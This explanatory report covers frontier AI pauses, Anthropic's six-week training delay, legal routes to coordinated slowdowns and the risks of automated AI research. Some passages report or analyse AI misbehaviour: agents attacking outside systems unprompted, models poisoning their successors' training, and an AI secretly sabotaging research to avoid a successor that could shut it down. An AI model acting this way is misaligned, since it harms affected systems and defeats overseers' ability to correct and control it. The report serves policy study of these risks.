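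Losing the lead would be a problem for a company that has already promised its future revenue to suppliers. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $530 billion on computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure averages $53 billion to $66 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. The remainder cannot cover staff and other expenses unless sales keep growing. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before the share offering, so it could survive a bad year or two, but a long unilateral halt would put its whole spending plan in doubt.

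A developer that gave up research automation alone might lose influence as well as revenue. A company that sells less can pay for less safety research, and it no longer has the most advanced models to study. Governments may also listen to it less. In forum discussions of a hypothetical Anthropic pause, some people say the company could pause alone only once. If the others carried on, it would have given up its lead and its credibility for little, and it would be in a weaker position to press for a joint pause later.

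RogerDearnaley puts numbers on this argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The comment describes a hypothetical company that estimates an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI itself, and 60% if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely if another developer went on to build it.

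The conclusion also depends on the chance that the company would win the race, p, and the chance that its stopping would lead everyone to stop, q. If it continues, things go well with probability 0.6 + 0.2p. If it stops, and we generously assume that a joint stop always ends well, the probability is 0.6 + 0.4q. Stopping is therefore better whenever q is greater than half of p. A company certain to win should stop only if it has more than an even chance of getting the others to stop, while one with a one-in-three chance of winning needs only about a 17% chance. With rivals a few months apart, no developer can be close to certain of winning, so the case for continuing is weaker than the 80% and 60% figures suggest.

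It is unclear whether one company's halt would lead others to halt. People who think it might cite spring 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities. The head of Germany's information-security agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. Sceptics reply that Mythos posed a specific danger that other experts could recognise and Anthropic could partly fix. A company that stopped over a general fear of losing control would need to publish something that also frightened specialists elsewhere. Otherwise, competitors could dismiss the halt as publicity or as the company's own technical failure.

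The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further, in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face that summer, Irving argued that nobody at a frontier company could rationally go on doing capabilities research. On this view, one company stopping makes it easier for the others to stop, and the danger is great enough to justify stopping even if they don't. Irving acknowledges that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

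Amodei's position leaves the option open in principle. Anthropic would stop, Amodei writes, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### The race to the top

Anthropic defends staying at the frontier mainly by arguing that a careful company there can improve the whole industry. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Safety methods spread once somebody publishes them. Good practices attract staff and customers, so rivals adopt them to compete. Published analyses of risk help the public oversee every developer.

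Amodei's best example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and Amodei asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If this is right, restraint helps Anthropic hire better staff, which makes up for part of the time it loses by moving more slowly.

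Amodei acknowledges a tension in the plan, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the field by leading. The plan still works for a company that is behind, Amodei adds, but less powerfully. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz uses both admissions to criticize Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that by racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to set an example, Anthropic gives other companies a reason to race as well as a reason to copy the example. He thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, so the industry gains too little safety to make up for the extra speed. And if a company can set a good example from second place, it has less excuse for insisting on first. Mowshowitz likes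 the recruitment story but cautions that candidates who want to fit in may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them.

Recent events support the claim that companies copy each other's good practices, though in this case Anthropic followed OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published years of data on the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Companies guard this figure because it shows how good their methods are. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the data to calculate that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the preceding years. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki accepted that competitors would learn something but thought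 shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind".

So a useful disclosure spread in under two weeks, and Anthropic did not have to start it. This makes Mowshowitz's point about second place more convincing. It does not settle the larger disagreement, because publishing a chart is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of research, and the race to the top has not yet produced an example of a rival matching a very large one.

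Some of Anthropic's former allies think its strategy has already failed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some of them argue it pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

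### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts on human intentions and values) and to protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

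Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale during the delay, as Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Separately, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had restricted its own staff's use of one model while testing continued. Amodei called these steps "costly delays", as quoted by Johnson in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The release pause threatens revenue more directly because it keeps finished products off the market.

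In the preceding months, Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical employees, most of them from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work with no end date. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now following. This may turn out to be the larger sacrifice, because a company can restart a training run in a day but cannot so easily rebuild teams whose leaders have gone to other work.

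Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development, give a median estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They suspect that their model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, but they still expect a much larger effect from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using new models for research, if the company kept that up throughout the period of rapid progress.

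A six-week delay to a training run can set Anthropic back by only a few days, because research continues in the meantime. Staff and agents go on testing ideas with the models they have, and the run that starts in January can make up most of the lost time by using what they find. The commercial cost is probably small too, since reaching a given capability a few days later would hardly change the company's position against its rivals. Amodei's phrase "very substantial" would be accurate only if the training run itself were what held progress back.

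Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and be moving on to the later stages as it would have anyway. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, lends this some support. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November one scores well above the best model on sale. Anthropic therefore had a strong new model to work on during the pause. Another commenter replied that someone inside would probably expose a sham because Amodei had made the announcement so publicly. Neither commenter had evidence about Anthropic's original schedule, which the company has not published.

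Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened that morning, but this is poor evidence of what restraint costs. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and the same essay announced several other measures and a plan for legislation. Nolan reports that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. The delay could have lowered the price while other news raised it by more. Learning what investors think of restraint would require seeing their responses to many such announcements, preferably including some that cost the developer more.

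### Why developers want common limits

AI companies have promised before to pause on their own. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each promised to halt development in certain circumstances if their models became critically dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders cited these promises in an August 2026 letter to the heads of the three companies, arguing that the time had come to act on them and asking all three to pause. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI did slow down for a time but had no interest in an extended pause.

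The policy analyst Samuel Hammond describes the companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. In his account, they can all see that the race is dangerous and would prefer that everyone stopped, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, and expects to lose if it alone slows down. Irving rejects the comparison because a company that fears disaster enough would be better off stopping, whatever the others did. Hammond and Irving disagree about how bad the outcome of the race would be. A company that thinks the danger is serious but uncertain will want to slow down and will want the others to do so too, which is roughly Amodei's position.

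The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 was an attempt to escape this trap. It asks for the means to slow development later if necessary, not for an immediate pause. Its signatories include employees of frontier companies, and its wording was loose enough for both Drake Thomas of Anthropic and the policy writer Dean Ball to sign. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40%. Ball has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

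Support from the companies' leaders became more explicit in the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage. Pachocki presented OpenAI's loss data as a step towards the same end. Neither Amodei, a chief executive, nor Pachocki, a chief scientist, committed his company to a particular speed, but it is unusual for competitors to ask in public for limits on their main product.

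Competition law is an obstacle to a private deal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when rivals agree to produce less. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly decided to delay their next models, customers could complain that the two largest suppliers had conspired to deny them a better product. A good motive may not protect the companies, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support.

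Hammond proposes an agreement modelled on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government arrange voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against competition claims. The companies would form a consortium with narrow exemptions from competition law. They could share safety practices, pay for independent testing, report incidents and coordinate delays, but could not use the arrangement to fix prices or divide up customers. An exemption for delays would need careful drafting, because outsiders may be unable to tell a delay meant for safety from one meant to protect profits.

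Pachocki's proposal would need less help from the government. Each company would separately adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Companies that independently choose the same published limit face less legal risk than companies that negotiate one, though detailed exchanges about future plans could still cause legal problems. But without an agreement, any company can drop its limit when a rival gets ahead.

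Legislation would solve both problems, since companies that obey the same law are not conspiring and cannot withdraw at will. In November, Amodei asked for a federal law of this kind, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It would protect companies that slow down against American competitors, but not against developers in countries without a similar law.

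## Why automated AI research is considered so dangerous

Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it speeds up progress while reducing people's part in it. Models may improve faster than anyone can test them. A fault in one model can affect the design of the next, and staff who leave the work to AI may lose the ability to notice such faults. Much of the research happens inside companies, out of public view. A company or state could also quickly turn a small lead into a very large one. These dangers don't depend on an intelligence explosion, though one would make them all worse.

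*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out much of this argument. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who received the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI. Developers have expressed the same worry. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control them, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems in July without being asked to.

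Some critics suspect that such warnings serve the companies' business. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that the growing share of AI-written code is evidence of a helpful tool, not "a great leap". Conitzer (2026), however, wonders in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* whether any company would really advertise how much damage its product can do. The argument does not depend on the companies' credibility, because many of its proponents work elsewhere.

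### Progress that outruns testing

Testing a model takes time, and faster progress makes the results go out of date sooner. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If progress were ten times as fast, models would improve as much in those eleven weeks as they now do in two years, and the finished assessment would describe systems the company had long since replaced.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects automation to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Agents can run experiments around the clock, but companies still need time to deliberate and governments need time to respond. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful models before facing very powerful ones.

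How far defences fall behind depends on the field. In computer security, AI can help defenders find and fix flaws about as quickly as it helps attackers exploit them. Defence is harder in biology, as Chan and colleagues explain. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

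Automation could also speed up safety research, and AI may surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general. Either would give society more time to prepare. But a developer can't count on safety research keeping up with capabilities research, because it is often harder to tell whether a model is safe than whether it is more capable.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

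A model that writes training code, builds practice tasks and grades the attempts has a large influence on its successor, and could pass on some faults by accident. If it scores persuasive answers above correct ones, the next model will learn to be persuasive, and may then grade its own successor by the same standard.

A model could also pass on its goals deliberately. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI might corrupt all later ones, and Chan and colleagues describe misaligned systems that "poison" the development of their successors. They give no example of a model doing this. If it did happen, the developer would have to fix the original model and also find out which later models it had affected.

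The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI would have good reason not to build a better one. The standard case for fearing advanced AI is that a very capable system may pursue goals that conflict with people's, and that nobody knows how to prevent this. Salib thinks an AI would face the same problem with its own replacement, which might compete with it for resources or shut it down.

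An AI could not be sure which goal its successor would learn, even if it trained the successor to maximise the same score, because AIs often learn goals that merely coincided with a high score during training. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, though half were useless.

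Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI and aligning the improved version with its own goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would therefore see the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could do so safely. Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to AIs.

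The AIs' preferences may not prevail, as Salib concedes. People might keep making AI more capable whatever the AIs preferred, or use tool-like systems that have no conception of their own goals to do it. An AI that had solved alignment would have no reason to wait. The first point is the strongest in 2026, because companies choose the research and their models routinely do it when asked.

If a model has reason to fear its successor, as Salib argues, that could even add to the danger. The model might secretly sabotage the research, for instance by adding bugs or spoiling data. Salib suggests that this could protect people from a dangerous superintelligence. But the model might also pass its own goals on to the successor, which is the corruption that Ord fears. A developer could not rely on the research in either case.

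### Research that people no longer understand

People who stop doing research lose chances to spot problems, and eventually the expertise to recognise them. A company may still require a person to approve each step, but Conitzer doubts that approval would remain meaningful, and compares the approver to a judge who must decide on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If judges hesitate to overrule a simple program on a familiar question, researchers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment that its even more capable successor is safe. Audits could test whether staff still understand the work, but they would help only if someone acted on bad results.

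Some researchers hope to automate safety research as well. Conitzer thinks AI can help but sees a contradiction in handing all of it over. If people build an AI to do all further alignment research and then step back, building that AI is the last alignment research they do, and every later model depends on whether they got it right.

Conitzer also describes a working group at an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group was asked to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from better computer security to a deep understanding of alignment, and one was to ensure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the answers varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, some an AI that runs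 factories and robots, and others an AI whose thinking people could not follow. The group was sceptical from the start, so its long list is weak evidence of what most experts would demand, but it does suggest that even specialists have no shared idea of what they are trying to prevent.

Outsiders are less likely than staff to notice a problem. Companies use new models internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone else knew. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what companies must measure. Only employees could then raise the alarm, and their company has a financial interest in continuing.

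### A small lead that becomes decisive

Faster progress makes a lead of a few months worth much more. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that, every 4.5 months, better software halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. At that rate, a developer three months ahead of its rival uses compute about 1.6 times as efficiently. If both developers moved ten times as fast and stayed three months apart, the leader would be about 100 times as efficient.

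Governments, courts and competitors could no longer restrain a powerful company or state if it could vastly outthink them. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in hacking. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack that state first.

However, a lead in software does not automatically bring a lead in power, because weapons and factories take time to build and rivals can copy methods or hire the people who know them. The danger is greatest where software can be used directly, as in hacking or persuasion, and where the leader keeps its best model secret.

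### When progress keeps accelerating

Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of compute is fixed. If the AI researchers double the efficiency of their software, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But they find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

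Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers are available to do it. The time it takes is therefore the previous time multiplied by

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above one and more time if r is below one, though even then progress never quite stops. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

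| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | about 16 months | about 22 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | about 10.7 months | about 9.5 months |
| 1.9 | 12 months | about 8.6 months | about 6.2 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about nine years. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall below one as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

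The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

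The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central figures for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean accelerating progress. But the uncertainty is very large, and the widest of the three 90% intervals runs from about 0.4 to 2.7. The data are also poor. For example, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which gives little information about how much work each person did.

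Using averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation, if r held steady and nothing else slowed it down. They assume that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume the pace would less than double, because people duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. This difference matters much less to the overall conclusion than whether r is really above one.

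### Whether compute is the bottleneck

The estimates of r may be too high because they come from years when compute was growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that frontier companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year while the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Some of the progress that the estimates of r attribute to researchers may have required the extra chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of methods that work better in larger training runs. Those methods would bring smaller gains if compute were fixed.

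A reasonable correction for this could remove the explosion altogether. Greenblatt's model gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so if labour and compute had grown at the same rate, r with compute fixed would be 0.55 times the measured value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and progress would slow down or at best hold steady.

The correction is too large if better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Each gain in efficiency lets researchers run more tests on the same chips if they can learn what they need from small models. But even large gains won't allow many more tests if they have to test ideas on models almost as large as the newest ones. Researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but they may learn little from a small experiment about what works at full size.

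Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If labour substitutes for compute less easily than Greenblatt's model assumes, adding labour while compute stays fixed eventually achieves almost nothing. In a simple version with equal weights, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the effective research, and no amount of labour can quite double it. Software improvements alone could then cause an intelligence explosion only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have caused one without AI.

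Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour and compute substitute for each other from changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. AI may also get better at choosing experiments, as TasteVal suggests, or find improvements that need no experiments. Compute is therefore the most serious known obstacle to an explosion, but it is too uncertain to rely on for safety.

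### How an acceleration could run out

Economists have shown that machines able to design better machines need not set off the intelligence explosion I. J. Good predicted. Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition under which AI progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in human labour or compute. Unlike the simple calculation with r, this condition also applies to research that people still partly do. The researchers roughly estimate that meeting it would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been around 9% per point, though it has been rising.

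So the feedback was probably not self-sustaining as of September 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with this, because feedback too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace of progress without making it keep rising.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. AI may improve some parts of model-building quickly and leave others almost unchanged. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels already run at 50% of maximum efficiency, perfecting them can only double their speed. AI could also become excellent at AI research without improving much at other work, such as jobs with little good training data.

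The time it takes to train each model also limits the pace of progress. A better model can't help to design its successor until the company has trained it, and large training runs can take three months or more. Ord shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless these cycles keep getting shorter. Even with three-month cycles, though, efficiency would rise sixteenfold in a year if every model doubled the efficiency of the last. Companies can also improve a finished model with further training, which takes less time than starting again.

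Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the word "probably". In *From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that fast growth in nature usually levels off into an S-shaped curve, but they can't say when growth in AI research would level off. Two of the economists reached a similar view in a note for METR (2026): many things could make an acceleration fizzle out, but there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of them.

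Eryk Salvaggio doubts that AI can direct research at all. Recent gains came largely from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and Salvaggio argues that these gains do not show progress in the other skills that research needs. Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas. If they train on each other's work, Salvaggio expects a feedback loop, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

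Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference but not yet published. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

This is good evidence that full automation had not arrived, but the danger doesn't depend on full automation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can still be part of the process, provided that each round of improvements makes further improvement easier. Progress limited to tasks with checkable answers could also be dangerous, because a computer can check whether a hacking attempt has worked as easily as it can check whether a bug is fixed.

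The turning point may also be hard to see. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics and asks how much further improvement each gain in AI's research ability produces, after allowing for research getting harder. If each gain produces a larger one, improvements build on themselves, but at first this may look like ordinary progress. Progress can also be fast while the feedback is weak, for instance because a company has bought more chips. The speed at which test scores rise therefore can't show whether an explosion has begun.

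Burtsev adds that improvements can build on themselves across an industry even if they would die out within any single company. One company's discovery gives another a better tool, and the second company's results later help the first. Sharing methods makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it could also keep the acceleration going.

### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger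 from AI worse. In 17 interviews, the researcher worried that society would not keep up.

Some interviewees worried about automated AI research even though they doubted that it would lead to explosive growth. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about such growth, so at least 11 people must have both expressed doubts and ranked the risk among the most serious. Compute was the obstacle they mentioned most often. Many also thought that AI would find it harder to come up with good research ideas, or to recognise them, than to carry them out.

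Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, and academics described a culture that rewards criticism. One academic said that raising the subject could make a person look like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that companies need to impress investors.

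They also disagreed about whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected such models to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.) Those who expected secrecy said that a company would not want to help its rivals and would need its scarce compute for research. Others said that companies need revenue too much to withhold their best products.

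The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them found through personal contacts or earlier work on the subject, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the risk. The interviews also took place before most of the progress of 2026, which may have changed some researchers' views in either direction.

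Participants were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Almost all favoured more transparency. Several worried that red lines would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. One forecaster warned that a rule precise enough to enforce, such as a score on a particular test, may no longer measure the danger people care about.

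## Telling ordinary coding help from AI research automation

Limiting automated AI research without restricting customers requires some way to distinguish the research from ordinary programming. This is hard because both use the same agent with the same tools. An agent that can read a codebase, run commands and test its own changes can repair either a payroll system or a training script, and the record of either session may show only a programmer asking why a job has crashed.

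Often the code is the same too. A developer that writes a faster kernel to serve customers more cheaply can usually use much of it in training. In the example from Larsen and Dean, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and customers take 19%, so a kernel that speeds up both equally frees more than three times as much compute for research as for customers. Under their limit, customers would take 51% and research about 20%, so the same kernel would mainly help customers. The kernel's effect depends on how the company divides its chips, which the engineer who asked for it may not know.

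A customer's session can also become part of AI research. In the same example, about 2% of compute goes to customer work that the developer later trains on, directly or in paraphrase. Someone who asks for help with a billing tool gets ordinary coding help, and the developer then uses the transcript to help train the next model.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) don't settle where ordinary coding help ends and AI research automation begins. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, defines RSI as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to improve itself again. The definition doesn't mention people, so a company's AI research could meet it even if staff approve every experiment.

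In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement (RSI), and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations makes sense because the Institute expects RSI to build up gradually through better models, tools and software for coordinating agents. The same model could be harmless in one set-up and need safeguards in another. But the Institute sees no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause.

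The possible criteria for telling ordinary coding help from AI research automation are the purpose of the work, the model's capability, how much the AI does alone, whether people understand the results, and how fast models are improving.

### The purpose of the work

Larsen and Dean count compute as "capabilities" compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also makes models safer. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. The classification depends on the work's effect rather than the researcher's intention, which an auditor could not check.

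A test of this kind exempts the billing fix and covers the training script, whichever model wrote it. A cap on research compute also needs this kind of definition.

Taken literally, though, "any positive effect" covers a better internal search tool or a more reliable file system, since both make researchers faster. It also covers some safety research. For example, a method that lets a weak model supervise a strong one also helps to train strong models. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot draw a crisp line. They think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can use supposedly harmless compute to advance capabilities by a large amount. That priority is reasonable for a rule that companies will try to get around, but it makes some safety research compete with capabilities research for a limited supply of chips.

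Companies would have a strong incentive to label capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean rank this misclassification among the attacks that worry them most, and warn that it can happen without deliberate deception. A team will tend to describe an experiment in whatever terms are likely to get it approved, perhaps as testing or product work. Larsen and Dean suggest that each public report on compute describe about 30 "non-capabilities" projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of the compute under that heading were mislabelled, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, but a reader would still have to recognise it from a short description. A company could also keep research out of its records, for instance by having a partner run the experiments on the partner's chips.

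IFP, an American think tank, prefers a narrower test. It would list the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. A company that exceeded the threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. Most AI research could continue. But IFP doesn't say which activities belong on the list, and a short list is easy to get around. A company barred from automating research on hacking could automate research on general programming ability and get much of the same result.

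The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government might enforce it by making companies use all their compute for inference. This option avoids most of the need to tell coding help from AI research. Research agents use inference too, so somebody would still have to separate customers' use from the company's own, but that is easier than judging a project's purpose because it depends mainly on whose account started the job.

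### How capable the model is

A rule could instead depend on what a model can do, regardless of what its users ask of it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models would meet it, for example, if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five).

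A developer can run a capability test before staff start using a model, and can't change the result by renaming projects. But a test for whether a model can fully replace human researchers gives a very late warning, since research could go up to ten times as fast while people still did a tenth of it. Anthropic's policy has a separate condition for such cases, based on the rate of progress.

Earlier versions of the policy also had a lower threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at fully automating entry-level AI research work and another at a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold it was then applying, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. The July version has no entry-level threshold,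 although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) judges the model to be well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the November card for Mythos 5.2 likewise says the model does not seem close to replacing them. Yet these models were already doing a large share of the company's research work, and a model can change how fast researchers work without being close to replacing them.

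A capability test alone also can't show whether a model is being used for ordinary coding or AI research. The same model can fix a billing tool and design an AI experiment, so a rule that withdrew it for its research ability would also take it from customers who use it for ordinary coding. Companies might respond by testing their models half-heartedly, since a poor result on a research test would keep a model below the limit. They could also get much the same work from a weaker model by giving it better tools and more attempts.

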